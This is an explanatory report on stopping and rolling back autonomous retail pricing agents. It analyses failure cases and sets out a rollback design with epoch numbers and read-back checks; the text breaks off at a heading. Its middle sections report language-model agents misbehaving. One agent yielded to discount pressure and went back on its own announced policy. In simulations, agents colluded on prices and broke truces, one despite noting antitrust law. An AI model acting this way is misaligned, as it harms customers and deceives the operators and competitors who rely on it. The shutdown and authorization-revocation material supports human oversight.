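# Kill switches and rollback for autonomous pricing agents, and why rollback must be tested before launch

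## What is a pricing agent, and what does it mean to stop it or roll it back?

A pricing agent is software that sets and publishes prices without a person approving each change. It may use fixed rules, a model trained on past sales, or a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. When an agent publishes wrong prices, the retailer has to stop it and correct the prices. A kill switch immediately removes the agent's ability to change prices. A rollback restores an earlier set of prices everywhere customers see them. A single command can do both, but a kill switch alone leaves the wrong prices in place.

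Companies publish little about how their pricing agents fail, so much of the evidence on stopping and reversing such software comes from marketplace repricing tools, securities trading, large software services and industrial safety. A lesson from a stock exchange may not hold for an online shop.

### The path of a price

A hypothetical retailer sells 40,000 products through a web shop, an online marketplace account, and stores with electronic shelf labels (small screens that replace paper price tags). Its agent reprices the whole catalogue every hour, making up to 960,000 price decisions a day, far more than staff could approve one at a time. One product is a kettle that costs the retailer $28 and sells for $40.

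To price the kettle, the agent reads input data: the supplier's cost, the stock level, recent sales and competitors' prices. Its rule is that 30 percent of the kettle's price must remain as margin, so it divides the supplier's cost of $28 by 0.7 and gets $40.

The proposed price must then pass the hard limits, which are rules outside the agent that reject a price before publication. Intelligence Node's *Pricing Strategy*, a vendor's guide, lists minimum margins and maximum price changes among them, along with approval steps for sensitive products. Keeping these rules outside the agent matters because a limit built into the agent may break along with it.

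A price that passes goes into the central price record in the retailer's price store, which is a database. It is then copied to the sales channels, which are the places where customers see the price, such as the web shop, the marketplace listing, the shelf label or an advertisement feed. Propagation time is the time between a price changing in the central record and the new price applying on a channel. For the invented retailer, it is 1 minute for the web shop, 15 minutes for the marketplace and 60 minutes for the shelf labels. These times are made up for illustration, and a real retailer would have to measure its own. Even when nothing fails, the kettle can have two different prices for most of an hour. The path ends with an order, when a customer buys at the price on that channel and the price becomes part of a transaction.

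To go back to earlier prices, the retailer needs a record of them. An approved price set is a complete, dated and unalterable record of prices that a named person or process accepted, and the newest one holds the "last approved prices". A complete set includes every price a product has on each channel. Target, the American retailer, defended its app in a lawsuit by saying that accurate pricing "can vary across stores and channels", according to the Associated Press's *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026). If the invented retailer's prices may differ by channel, its approved set needs up to 120,000 entries, three for each product. Price experiments add more entries, because a product then has several correct prices on one channel. Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform, ran a trial that showed shoppers different prices for the same item at the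 same time, and said in December 2025 that it would stop, according to CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*.

### Three kinds of agent, and how far retailers use them

A rule-based repricer applies if-then rules that the seller sets on a dashboard. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a small version for an experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. The user picks a starting price and two rules, one for when the user's offer holds the Buy Box (the slot in which a marketplace shows a single seller's offer for a product) and one for when a competitor's does. Each rule can keep the price, fix it at some value, raise or lower it by a set amount, or tie it to the competitor's price. Boundary rules apply when the calculated price falls outside the permitted range. With only nine possible prices, this dashboard still allows 67,068 strategies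 that behave differently, so a seller cannot always foresee what even a simple repricer will do when it competes with another seller's.

Commercial repricers have more settings. *How to Use Seller Assistant Repricer* (Lewis, 2026) describes one that changes prices within minutes of a competitor's move and is a different product from Amazon's Seller Assistant. Lewis advises sellers to enter cost data and a minimum and maximum price for each product before they turn it on. Hillenbrand and colleagues, citing a 2023 study, consider rule-based tools far more common in online retail than learned ones. The study predates the current products, but the ranking may well still hold.

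A learned model uses data to estimate how customers respond to prices, then picks the price that best serves a goal such as profit or clearing stock. The Associated Press cites a survey by the consulting firm Simon-Kucher of more than 2,200 business leaders, 28% of whom said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization". Some of them may mean software that recommends a price to a manager, which would not be a pricing agent in the sense used here. The AP says it is unclear how widely retailers use AI to help set prices.

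A language-model agent works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Software called a harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, which determine how much the agent can do alone. Reid and colleagues note that rule-based automation has loops too, but the language model is more general. It can take an instruction that nobody foresaw when the software was written.

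Vendors now sell pricing agents to retailers. Revionics (2026), a pricing-software company, announced general availability of a system of several agents, one of which enforces the retailer's business rules and executes the price changes. An earlier report, Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Revionics announces alpha release for multi-agent AI pricing system*, describes the agents as a layer over the company's existing predictive model, so one product can combine a learned model with a language model. Crowdfund Insider's *Revionics Debuts Multi-Agent AI Pricing System* gives a sample instruction to find the products whose elasticity (the sensitivity of sales to price) changed most and change their prices by 10% while keeping a 2% margin. In a catalogue of 40,000 products, an instruction like that could change a great many prices.

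On the buyers' side, FashionUnited's *The Very Group turns to agentic AI to modernise retail pricing* reports a three-year agreement between the British online retailer and UiPath, an automation company. The consultancy BCG's more reserved *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Retail Merchandising* places the pricing agent in a "future model", and even there the agent recommends a price response. Most of this evidence comes from vendors describing their own products. It is better evidence that retailers can buy language-model pricing agents than of how many retailers let one publish prices unattended.

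Amazon's Seller Assistant, a tool for independent merchants on its marketplace, blurs the line. When Amazon added agentic functions in September 2025, the assistant could act only with the seller's permission. A year later, Amazon introduced workflows that run while the seller is logged out. Westmoreland (2026) writes in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* that they can "execute routine tasks like restocking and pricing adjustments" within guardrails the seller defines. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* that, according to Amazon, a person still approves actions before they happen.

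The two statements are only loosely consistent, but the product's director, Chris Jones, offers a way to reconcile them in Clubic's *Amazon laisse désormais une IA gérer une partie de la boutique*. He says the seller decides how autonomous each workflow is, from recommending to acting, and Amazon asks for approval "as a general rule" when an action affects the business. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation, Launches Plugin For Quick And* (2026) likewise describes workflows that either recommend or act, depending on the seller's permissions. A Seller Assistant workflow is a pricing agent in the strict sense only if it has permission to change prices without asking for approval.

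Amazon says that hundreds of thousands of sellers actively use the assistant and accept more than 90% of its recommendations. Rijo notes that Amazon doesn't explain how it calculated its user figures. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Sellers may find the advice good, or they may approve it without much thought, in which case the approval step protects them less than it appears to.

How often prices change depends on the retailer. Decodo, a company that sells web-data collection, tracked product prices about every four hours in 2026. Its *How AI Will Change Black Friday for Businesses?* (2026) reports about 12 changes a week for a tracked product at Amazon, about 8 at the grocery chain Kroger, and fewer than two a year at the pharmacy chain CVS. Three in ten price changes had reversed by the next check. Decodo has a commercial interest in these figures because they help sell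 its service. If they are roughly right, though, prices at some retailers routinely change and then change back, and an outside observer could not tell a rollback from ordinary repricing.

Prices on store shelves change more slowly. Electronic labels, long familiar in Europe and Asia, are spreading in the United States, and Walmart plans to put them in all its American stores. But retailers typically update them on a schedule, often weekly, according to Asa Farquhar of the retail-technology vendor Relex Solutions, who told the Associated Press that price changes throughout the day are "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. In a public letter quoted by CBS News, Walmart denies using dynamic pricing. Electronic labels make hourly repricing technically possible, but an agent that does it, like the invented retailer's, changes prices more often than American stores ordinarily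 do.

### Stopping, freezing, restoring prices, restoring software

Suppose a supplier's file lists the cost of the kettle as $2.80 instead of $28. At 14:00 the agent divides this cost by 0.7 and publishes a price of $4. The retailer's hard limit against selling below cost relies on the same file, so it doesn't block the price. An employee notices at 14:10. People might use "turning it off" or "rolling it back" to mean any of four actions, which affect the kettle's price differently.

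Stopping the agent removes its power to change prices, but the central record still holds $4, so the web shop goes on selling a $28 kettle for $4 until somebody changes the price. The other two channels start showing the wrong price only after the stop, because it was already on its way to them when the employee pressed the button. The marketplace switches from $40 to $4 at 14:15, and the shelf labels follow at 15:00.

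Freezing current prices blocks every change, whether a person or software makes it. The web shop stays at $4, and the employee cannot correct it until she lifts the freeze. If the freeze also blocks updates in transit, the marketplace and the shelf labels stay at $40. If it covers only the central record, the $4 price still reaches them.

Rollback in the strict sense means restoring the last approved price set to the central record and sending it out to the channels. If updates arrive in order and the delays are constant, the web shop recovers at 14:11. The marketplace shows $4 from 14:15 to 14:25, and the shelf labels show it from 15:00 to 15:10. Every channel therefore has the wrong price for ten minutes, the interval between the error and the rollback, but at different times. If nobody has stopped the agent, it rereads the faulty file at 15:00 and publishes $4 again.

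Programmers often use "rollback" to mean restoring an earlier version of the agent's software, which can be confusing. This replaces the code or the model but leaves the price record unchanged. No price changes until the next hourly run, when the older version divides the same wrong cost by the same 0.7. Restoring the software helps when a new release caused the fault, but even then the bad prices remain in effect until a later run replaces them.

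The table gives the kettle's price at 15:30 under these assumptions, with the supplier's file still wrong.

| Action at 14:10 | Web shop | Marketplace | Shelf label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Freeze all prices, including updates in transit | $4 | $40 | $40 |
| Restore earlier prices, agent still running | $4 | $4 | $40 (until 16:00) |
| Restore earlier software, agent still running | $4 | $4 | $4 |
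| Stop the agent and restore earlier prices | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Only the combination in the last row restores all three channels, and only if nothing goes wrong. An hourly run over 40,000 products takes time, so a price that the agent issued at 14:09 may reach the price store at 14:11 and overwrite the restored one. An epoch number, which is a counter attached to every price write, prevents this. Raising it makes the price store refuse writes issued before the increase. The marketplace might also reject or lose the correction, so the retailer needs a read-back check, which reads prices from the channels themselves after a rollback to confirm that they match the approved price set. This check can be run too early. At 14:30 all three channels show $40 for the kettle, but the shelf labels will later show $4 for ten minutes, so only a check after 15:10 can confirm that the rollback is complete.

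A rollback does not change the orders of customers who already bought the kettle at $4. The retailer can only address those orders through compensation, which is a new action, such as a refund or a cancelled order, that offsets an effect the retailer cannot reverse.

The agent runs every hour, so many of its faults show up in daily use, but the kill switch and the rollback may go unused for months. If the rollback's marketplace password expires, nobody will notice until someone tests the rollback or needs it. A defect that stays hidden like this in a rarely used control is a latent fault. A drill, the planned use of an emergency control to find out whether it works, would expose the expired password while the kettle is still priced at $40.

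## What goes wrong with automated prices, and which failures does a rollback repair?

A rollback repairs a pricing failure if the retailer has correct earlier prices to restore and the cause doesn't produce the wrong prices again. The kettle with the mistyped cost has a correct earlier price, but the agent will keep setting the wrong one until somebody stops it. Documented failures vary a good deal in how well they meet these two conditions. The clearest examples are old and involve simple rule-based software, while the evidence on language-model agents comes mostly from small trials and simulations.

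### A loop between two sellers

*The Making of a Fly* is an out-of-print book on developmental biology. In spring 2011, Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) traced the price of the new copies to two sellers' repricing rules.

Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule makes sense on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else, while bordeebook owned none and counted on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. To fill an order, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it would need a margin.

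Together the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in every daily cycle. After n cycles a starting price p becomes p × 1.2684ⁿ, so it grows about 27% a day and doubles roughly every three days. The price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). A price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach that peak.

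The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. That is 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. If profnath had switched its old rule back on, prices would have started climbing again from $135. A rollback alone therefore lowers the prices in such a loop but doesn't stop them from rising again. Stopping either seller's software would have ended the growth but left both prices in the millions.

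Prices can also fall in the same way. If two sellers undercut each other by profnath's factor, each cycle multiplies the price by 0.9966. At one cycle a day, hardly anyone would notice. But some repricers now react within minutes, and with a cycle every 15 minutes the price would fall by about 28% a day.

### A tool that ignored its minimum prices

Profnath and bordeebook probably lost little, because an overpriced book finds no buyers. Underpriced goods, however, sell fast. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, 2014, the repricing service RepricerExpress cut many sellers' prices on Amazon's British site to one penny.

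Reports differ on how many items were affected. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reports hundreds, and Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reports thousands. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* cites an estimate of up to 75 million from FeedVisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. It puts the number of affected sellers at around 2,000, which would mean an average of up to 37,500 items each. That seems too high if the error mostly affected small, independent companies, as the Independent reports, unless FeedVisor counted every unit in stock.

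Fortune describes a self-reinforcing loop that repriced the goods down to a penny. Many sellers' repricers undercutting one another would fit that description, but that doesn't explain why the software went below the minimum price sellers had set for each product, which it was never supposed to do. The company's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said afterwards that his staff were still trying to identify the cause.

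Judith Blackford, who ran the baby-clothes shop Kiddymania, said she lost about £20,000 overnight. A seller quoted by Fortune reported losing stock worth $15,000 within 40 minutes. The trade magazine MCV reported that customers of another shop had placed 1,600 orders by the time the owner heard of the problem. It also reported that a customer bought 59 mobile phones for a penny each.

Sellers who shipped their own goods could cancel these orders, but those who used Fulfilment by Amazon, under which Amazon stores and dispatches the goods, had less control. Amazon said that it immediately cancelled the vast majority of orders, but it couldn't cancel those it had already dispatched. One seller, Lora Von Bury, wrote that 50 hours later an Amazon employee stopped only 2 of her 30 remaining orders. Cancelling orders also hurt sellers, because Amazon scores them on cancellations. Stuart Cameron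 of the retailer Face & Co told Business Insider that his account's rating fell from excellent to poor within hours.

Restoring the listed prices would have prevented further penny orders but would not have stopped parcels already on their way. Sellers would also have had to bypass RepricerExpress to restore them, because the faulty tool might have corrupted the corrections. A kill switch that relies on the faulty tool could fail for the same reason. When the agent is a vendor's online service, the surest way to stop it is to cut off its access to the marketplace account.

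### Wrong data and a wrong rule

A repricer can also work as designed and publish absurd prices because its data are wrong. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's British seller forum, Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S reported that a £9.99 product had dropped to £1.26 although no repricing software was active. The seller later blamed Amazon's button that matches the featured offer's price. Other sellers in the thread blamed false shipping fees in Amazon's data. One of them, who used the repricer Bqool, had sold £6 items for 67p more than 300 times and expected to lose £2 to £3 on each.

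According to this seller, Bqool subtracted the false fee from the price. That is plausible, because a repricer that aims for a total of £6 including delivery and reads a shipping fee of £5.33 will price the product at 67p. However, the posts are anecdotes from people who had lost money and hoped for compensation, and the thread contains no explanation from Amazon.

The Bqool user turned the repricer off and then uploaded new prices every 30 minutes until ten at night, which was in effect a manual rollback. Another seller wrote that the error kept moving on and off listings, which may be why one correction wasn't enough. Afterwards the Bqool user complained of inaccurate sales rates in a catalogue of more than 3,000 products. Inaccurate sales rates would affect a learned model more than a rule-based one. The learned model could treat 300 sales in an evening as normal demand, and restoring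 the prices wouldn't remove those sales from its data.

A faulty instruction caused the pricing error at 6pm.com, a discount shop owned by the online retailer Zappos. Consumerist's *Zappos Eats $1.6 Million In Pricing Snafu* (2010) reprints the explanation from Zappos's chief executive, Tony Hsieh. Entering a rule into the pricing engine took near-programmer skills, and somebody left out a few symbols. The resulting rule capped every product the company sold only on 6pm.com at $49.95. Consumerist's summary, that everything in the store went to $49.95, overstates the error because cheaper goods and items also sold on Zappos.com kept their prices.

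The error lasted from midnight until around six in the morning, according to a company blog post quoted by The Register (2010), and staff then shut down the site until they had fixed the prices. The error cost over $1.6 million, or more than $250,000 an hour. Zappos honoured the orders, although Hsieh said its terms did not require it to.

Of all these cases, 6pm.com is the best suited to a rollback. The previous evening's prices were presumably still right at six in the morning, and the cause was a single new rule that staff could withdraw. Stopping the engine would have left the $49.95 prices in place. Closing the site prevented more underpriced orders, but it also prevented every other sale.

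### Discounts on request

Language-model agents can lose money through what they agree to in conversation. In 2025, Anthropic let an agent based on its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the checkout prices and dealt with customers over Slack (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025).

Metal cubes became popular with the staff, and the agent quoted prices for them without researching their cost, so it sold some at a loss. It gave discount codes to employees who pressed for discounts, and others used those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

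A rollback would repair little of this. A cube the shop has never sold before has no earlier price to restore. Discount codes are not part of the price list, so they keep working after the list returns to an approved state unless the same command also cancels them. And because the agent went back to discounting so soon after its announcement, restoring the prices and restarting the same agent might solve the problem for only a few days.

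In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts procedure among the most effective changes. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it was instructed to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also installed a second agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. A retailer that monitored only discounts would have missed the increase in refunds and credits. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of the manager.

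The developer itself reported the results of both phases, which involved a few vending machines whose customers enjoyed tricking the agent, so the error rates may not apply to an ordinary shop. The experiment has since moved to a setting more like an ordinary shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a boutique, backed by Anthropic, where an agent called Luna handles pricing, hiring and inventory.

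### Agents that keep prices high

Pricing failures can also benefit the seller. In 2026, Andon Labs, the safety-testing company that ran the office shop with Anthropic, had three newer models operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

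Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later moved towards similar coordination.

Agents don't need to exchange messages to keep prices up. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three to eight agents playing a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of sellers competing on price. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

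How far pricing agents raise prices depends on how many compete and how alike they are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, making each one patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The increase was only 10% when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and 7% when two agents had unequal access to data on competitors' past prices. Three patient agents reached 36%, but five reached only 3%.

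How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and posted a new price every period. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results and updated less often moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

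In one illustrative run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a period without sales. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the highest permitted price in period 21 and stayed there. If the rule's owner had rolled back its price, the climb would probably have started again, because neither the rule nor the agent would have changed.

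These are laboratory markets, and Keppo and colleagues say that language-model pricing is too recent to provide field data at scale. For older pricing software, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field research on German petrol stations. Where two stations were each other's only local competitors, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. The effect can therefore occur outside the laboratory, though nobody has yet measured its size for language-model agents in shops.

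### What hard limits prevent

A rollback acts after customers have seen the wrong price, whereas a hard limit blocks that price before anyone can order at it, so nothing needs restoring. If bordeebook had set a maximum of $200 when its price was $135, the loop would have stopped at $171, because the next step, to $217, would have exceeded the limit. A minimum price of £4 would have blocked the 67p sales. At 6pm.com, a rule against cutting any price by more than 30% in a day would have rejected $49.95 for every product that had cost more than about $71 the evening before.

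The sellers who used RepricerExpress had set minimum prices, but these failed. The minimums were part of the same software that calculated the prices. Amazon had recently added its own minimum and maximum price fields to listings, and Richard Stubbings, the merchant who wrote the Practical Ecommerce article, thought Amazon might now bar repricing tools from changing them. Without such a bar, a faulty tool could overwrite the limits along with the price.

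Even a limit outside the agent can fail. The kettle's limit used the same wrong cost as the agent. At 6pm.com, the faulty rule was itself a limit, a maximum price that somebody had written incorrectly. Good limits make rollbacks necessary less often, but a retailer still needs to be able to do one.

### Slow drift and faulty approved prices

Hard limits are weakest against errors that accumulate in small steps. Suppose the $40 kettle rises by 0.5% a day because the agent and a competitor's agent keep raising prices in response to each other. After 40 days it costs $48.83, about 22% more. A limit of 5% a day never blocks any of these increases, and anyone who compares today's price with yesterday's sees a difference of less than 25 cents. Only a comparison with the price on a fixed earlier date, or with costs, reveals the change.

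A rollback doesn't help much here either. If the newest approved price set is a week old, restoring it lowers the kettle's price only to $47.16. Restoring a set from 40 days ago would return the kettle to $40, but also bring back the old prices of products whose costs have risen since. A new pricing decision is therefore a better fix for slow drift than an emergency control.

The approved price set may also be wrong. If 6pm.com had automatically approved its current prices at one o'clock every night, the newest set would have contained the $49.95 prices, and a rollback at six would have restored them. The read-back check would have passed, because it only compares the channels with the approved set. Somebody has to compare the set with something independent, such as costs or an older set, to find this fault.

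The table assumes that the kill switch and the rollback themselves work.

| Failure | How visible is it? | Is stopping the agent enough? | Does a rollback repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop between sellers | Obvious to anyone who looks, but an upward loop brings no surge of orders | No, the growth ends but the absurd prices remain | Yes, if the rule changes before the agent restarts |
| Tool ignores minimum prices | High, through a sudden surge of orders | No, the penny prices remain | Yes for listed prices, if the correction bypasses the tool; no for dispatched goods |
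| Wrong input data | High for large errors, low for small ones | No | Yes, if the agent stays off until the data are right |
| Wrong pricing rule | High if many prices change at once | No | Yes, if staff also withdraw the rule |
| Discounts granted on request | Low in the price list, higher in the profit margin | Only for new discounts; existing codes still work | Partly; somebody must also cancel the codes |
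| Slow drift, including high prices between agents | Low | No, the raised prices remain | Only with a set from before the drift, which may be out of date |
| Faulty approved price set | Low until somebody restores it | Only if the prices now in force are correct | No, it puts the faulty prices into force |

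## How should one command restore the last approved prices?

The command must first stop the agent, then copy the approved prices from the central record to every channel. It must also keep the agent stopped until someone has dealt with the cause. The design below does this for the invented retailer with 40,000 products. Most of the design's parts come from databases and cloud services, and a real retailer would have to adapt them to its own systems.

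### The steps and their order

The price store needs a pointer, a short entry that identifies the price set in force. Any change to a product's price that the store has accepted since the pointer last moved overrides that product's price in the set. The kettle's current price is therefore the newest of its changes since then, or its price in the set if there are none.

The agent can write to the store only with a permit from a separate control service. Each permit carries the epoch number at the time of issue. Staff who change prices by hand write under their own permission, which the command does not affect.

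```
restore(scope, set_id, command_id, person):
    check that this person may use this scope
    if command_id is in the log: resume after its last finished step

    hold[scope]    = true               # no new permits for the agent
    epoch[scope]   = epoch[scope] + 1   # permits already issued stop working
    check that set_id is undamaged
    pointer[scope] = set_id             # the approved prices now apply

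    discard older price updates still in the queues
    clear cached prices
    send the approved prices to every channel
    wait for each channel's propagation time, then read its prices back
    resend, or take off sale, whatever does not match
    (log every step as it finishes)

release(scope, person):
    check that this person may release this scope
    hold[scope] = false                 # the agent can get a new permit
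```

The order of the first four actions matters. If the command raised the epoch number before placing the hold, the agent could obtain a new permit with the new number in between. The command checks the price set after the stop, so a damaged set cannot delay the stop.

The command moves the pointer last, after stopping the agent, because a server can fail halfway through. If it fails between those two steps, the prices are still wrong, but the agent can't make them worse, and somebody can issue the command again. If the pointer moved first, the same failure would leave the agent running and able to overwrite the restored prices.

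### A price that arrives two seconds late

At 14:10:00 the employee issues the command for the whole catalogue, and the epoch number rises from 7 to 8. The agent's 14:00 run is still working through the products. The supplier's faulty file lists a $35 toaster at $3.50, so at 14:09:58 the agent sent a price of $5 instead of $50, under a permit numbered 7. The network delays this write by four seconds.

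| Time | Event | Toaster's central price without an epoch number | With an epoch number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:09:58 | The agent sends a price of $5 | $50 | $50 |
| 14:10:00 | The employee issues the command | $50 | $50 |
| 14:10:02 | The agent's write reaches the store | $5 | $50 |

Without an epoch number, the store accepts the write because it comes from a known program and is newer than the pointer's last move. The toaster's price, which was right until then, becomes wrong two seconds after the rollback, and a minute later the web shop shows $5. Since the agent has stopped, no later run will correct the price. With an epoch number, the store compares the write's epoch, 7, with the current epoch, 8, and refuses the write.

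Waiting a few seconds before restoring the prices would work for this toaster but would not catch every late write. Kleppmann (2016) describes a GitHub incident in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. Programs can also pause, sometimes for minutes, so an agent that checks its permission just before each write can still write late if it pauses between the check and the write.

Kleppmann's remedy, the fencing token, is the same as the epoch number. One program receives the number 33 and pauses. A second receives 34 and writes. When the first resumes and sends its write, the storage server rejects 33 because it has already processed 34. In a rollback, the command should raise the number in the store directly. If the number rose only when the first write carrying it arrived, the store could still accept the toaster's late price before that write. The technique is used in production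 elsewhere. Cloudera, a data-software company, documents it for the file system HDFS, where a server that takes over raises the epoch and the storage nodes must ignore requests with a lower one.

A large outage in October 2025 involved the kind of late write that the epoch number prevents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how Amazon's cloud-computing business lost the network addresses of one of its databases. Several copies of a program applied "plans", lists of the servers that should receive traffic. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in force. While one copy was unusually delayed, a second applied a much newer plan. The first copy's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which a check at every write would have prevented.

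Raising the epoch number is useless unless the system that receives an action enforces it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, scheduled an action before a shutdown and let it arrive afterwards. The action went through in two runs that only cancelled the agent's task, and in one that raised the epoch in a central ledger but didn't enforce it where the action arrived. When the receiving system also enforced the epoch, it refused the late action, even after a restart. These were a handful of runs in a purpose-built simulation, but the result follows from the design and probably holds outside the simulation.

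An epoch number in a retailer's price store does not stop an agent that has its own login to the marketplace. It is safer to give the channel passwords only to a simple sending program that compares epoch numbers before every message. If the agent is a vendor's service with direct access, the command must also withdraw that access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from removing its identity and credentials. Ending the session may not be enough here, because the agent's registration can remain.

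An on/off flag in the price store would also have refused the toaster's price. But once somebody turned the flag back on to release the agent, the store would accept a write still queued from before the rollback. An epoch check would refuse that write because its epoch number would still be 7.

Some of the refused writes will be good ones. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, study such checks on language-model agents and point out that a plain version check reacts to harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. This can be a nuisance in everyday operation, but it does little harm after a rollback, because if the store refuses a correct new price, the product keeps its approved one.

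### One pointer instead of 40,000 rows

The obvious way to restore prices, copying each approved price back into the central record, can take minutes. If the store can write 200 rows a second, 40,000 rows take 200 seconds, and the kettle's price may be among the last restored. The seller whom Fortune quoted about RepricerExpress lost stock at about $375 a minute, so three extra minutes can matter.

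The larger problem is that copying can be interrupted. If it stops after 25,000 rows, the record holds a mixture of approved and faulty prices, and staff can't tell from an entry which kind it is. Moving the pointer changes only one entry, so all 40,000 products switch to the approved prices at once or not at all. The agent's changes no longer affect prices, but they stay in the store so staff can examine them later.

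This design requires every system that needs a price to look it up through the pointer. A report or an advertisement feed that reads the agent's changes directly would keep using $4. The method also requires a price store that the retailer controls. A shop on a hosted platform may have to send prices through the platform's interface one at a time, and the retailer then needs to know at any moment how much of the copying is done.

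The AWS outage also shows the risk of deleting old sets automatically. After the late write put the old plan back in force, a clean-up routine deleted it because it was many generations out of date, which left the address record empty. The deletion also left the system unable to apply any later plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand and took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses. A retailer that automatically deletes old price sets could likewise delete the prices in force, because a rollback deliberately returns to an old set. The store should refuse to delete any set that a pointer refers to.

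The approved set has no price for a product the retailer added later. The shop must treat that product as unavailable until somebody prices it, and must not fall back on the agent's price or, worse, treat the missing price as zero.

### From the central record to the customer

Moving the pointer corrects the central record but not the channels. In the kettle example, the $4 updates for the marketplace and the shelf labels were already on their way. If they are still in the retailer's own queues, the command can discard them before either channel shows $4. It should discard only price updates from the old epoch, since the same queues may carry stock levels or product recalls. If an update is delayed inside the marketplace, the retailer can't discard it and has to send a correction after it.

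Caches are temporary copies that make web pages load faster. The command must clear them after it moves the pointer, because caches cleared earlier will refill with the faulty price. A cache that the retailer can't clear will show the faulty price until the copy expires. AWS had restored its address records by 2:25 a.m., but customers regained access gradually until 2:40, as their cached records expired.

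Sending all prices at once can slow the recovery. Several hours after the database was back, the AWS system that distributes network settings fell behind on updates that had accumulated during the outage, and it did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m. A retailer can avoid some of this delay by first restoring the products whose current prices are furthest from the approved ones. If the supplier's file damaged the prices of 1,500 products, those come before the other 38,500, and the most underpriced come first. The command should still send the rest afterward, because the retailer's record of what each channel shows may be wrong.

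The web shop's checkout should always read the price from the central record, not just in an emergency. This protects the shop even before the restored price has reached every page. A customer who put the kettle in her basket at $4 and goes to pay at 14:10:30 then sees $40 before she confirms. Otherwise, she could still buy it at $4 from an old page. A store till can also read the central price, but the shelf label may still show $4. Charging the customer $40 without telling her would create a new problem, so the retailer has to decide beforehand which price the till should honour.

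On the marketplace, the retailer doesn't control the checkout, so it can only correct the price or take the offer off sale, for instance by setting the stock to zero. Taking a badly underpriced product off sale first may be quicker if the marketplace processes stock changes faster than price changes, so the retailer should measure both in advance.

The read-back check has to wait for each channel's propagation time and should then read prices as a customer would see them, because the interface that accepted a correction may report $40 while the page still shows $4. Some pages won't load, and some labels won't respond. When evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol classifies the outcome as "indeterminate", and no timeout turns that into success. Any price the check couldn't read should likewise go on the list of open problems.

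The retailer then stays in this state until a named person releases the agent. The agent can still calculate prices at 15:00 and 16:00 without publishing them, so staff can compare them with the restored prices to see whether the fault has gone. If the hold ended automatically after an hour, the agent would restart even if nobody had corrected the supplier's file. After the outage involving two of its programs, AWS disabled both worldwide and said it would fix the fault before switching them on again. Prices slowly go out of date during such a hold, but staff can still adjust the urgent ones by hand.

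### When the marketplace accepts 90% of the prices

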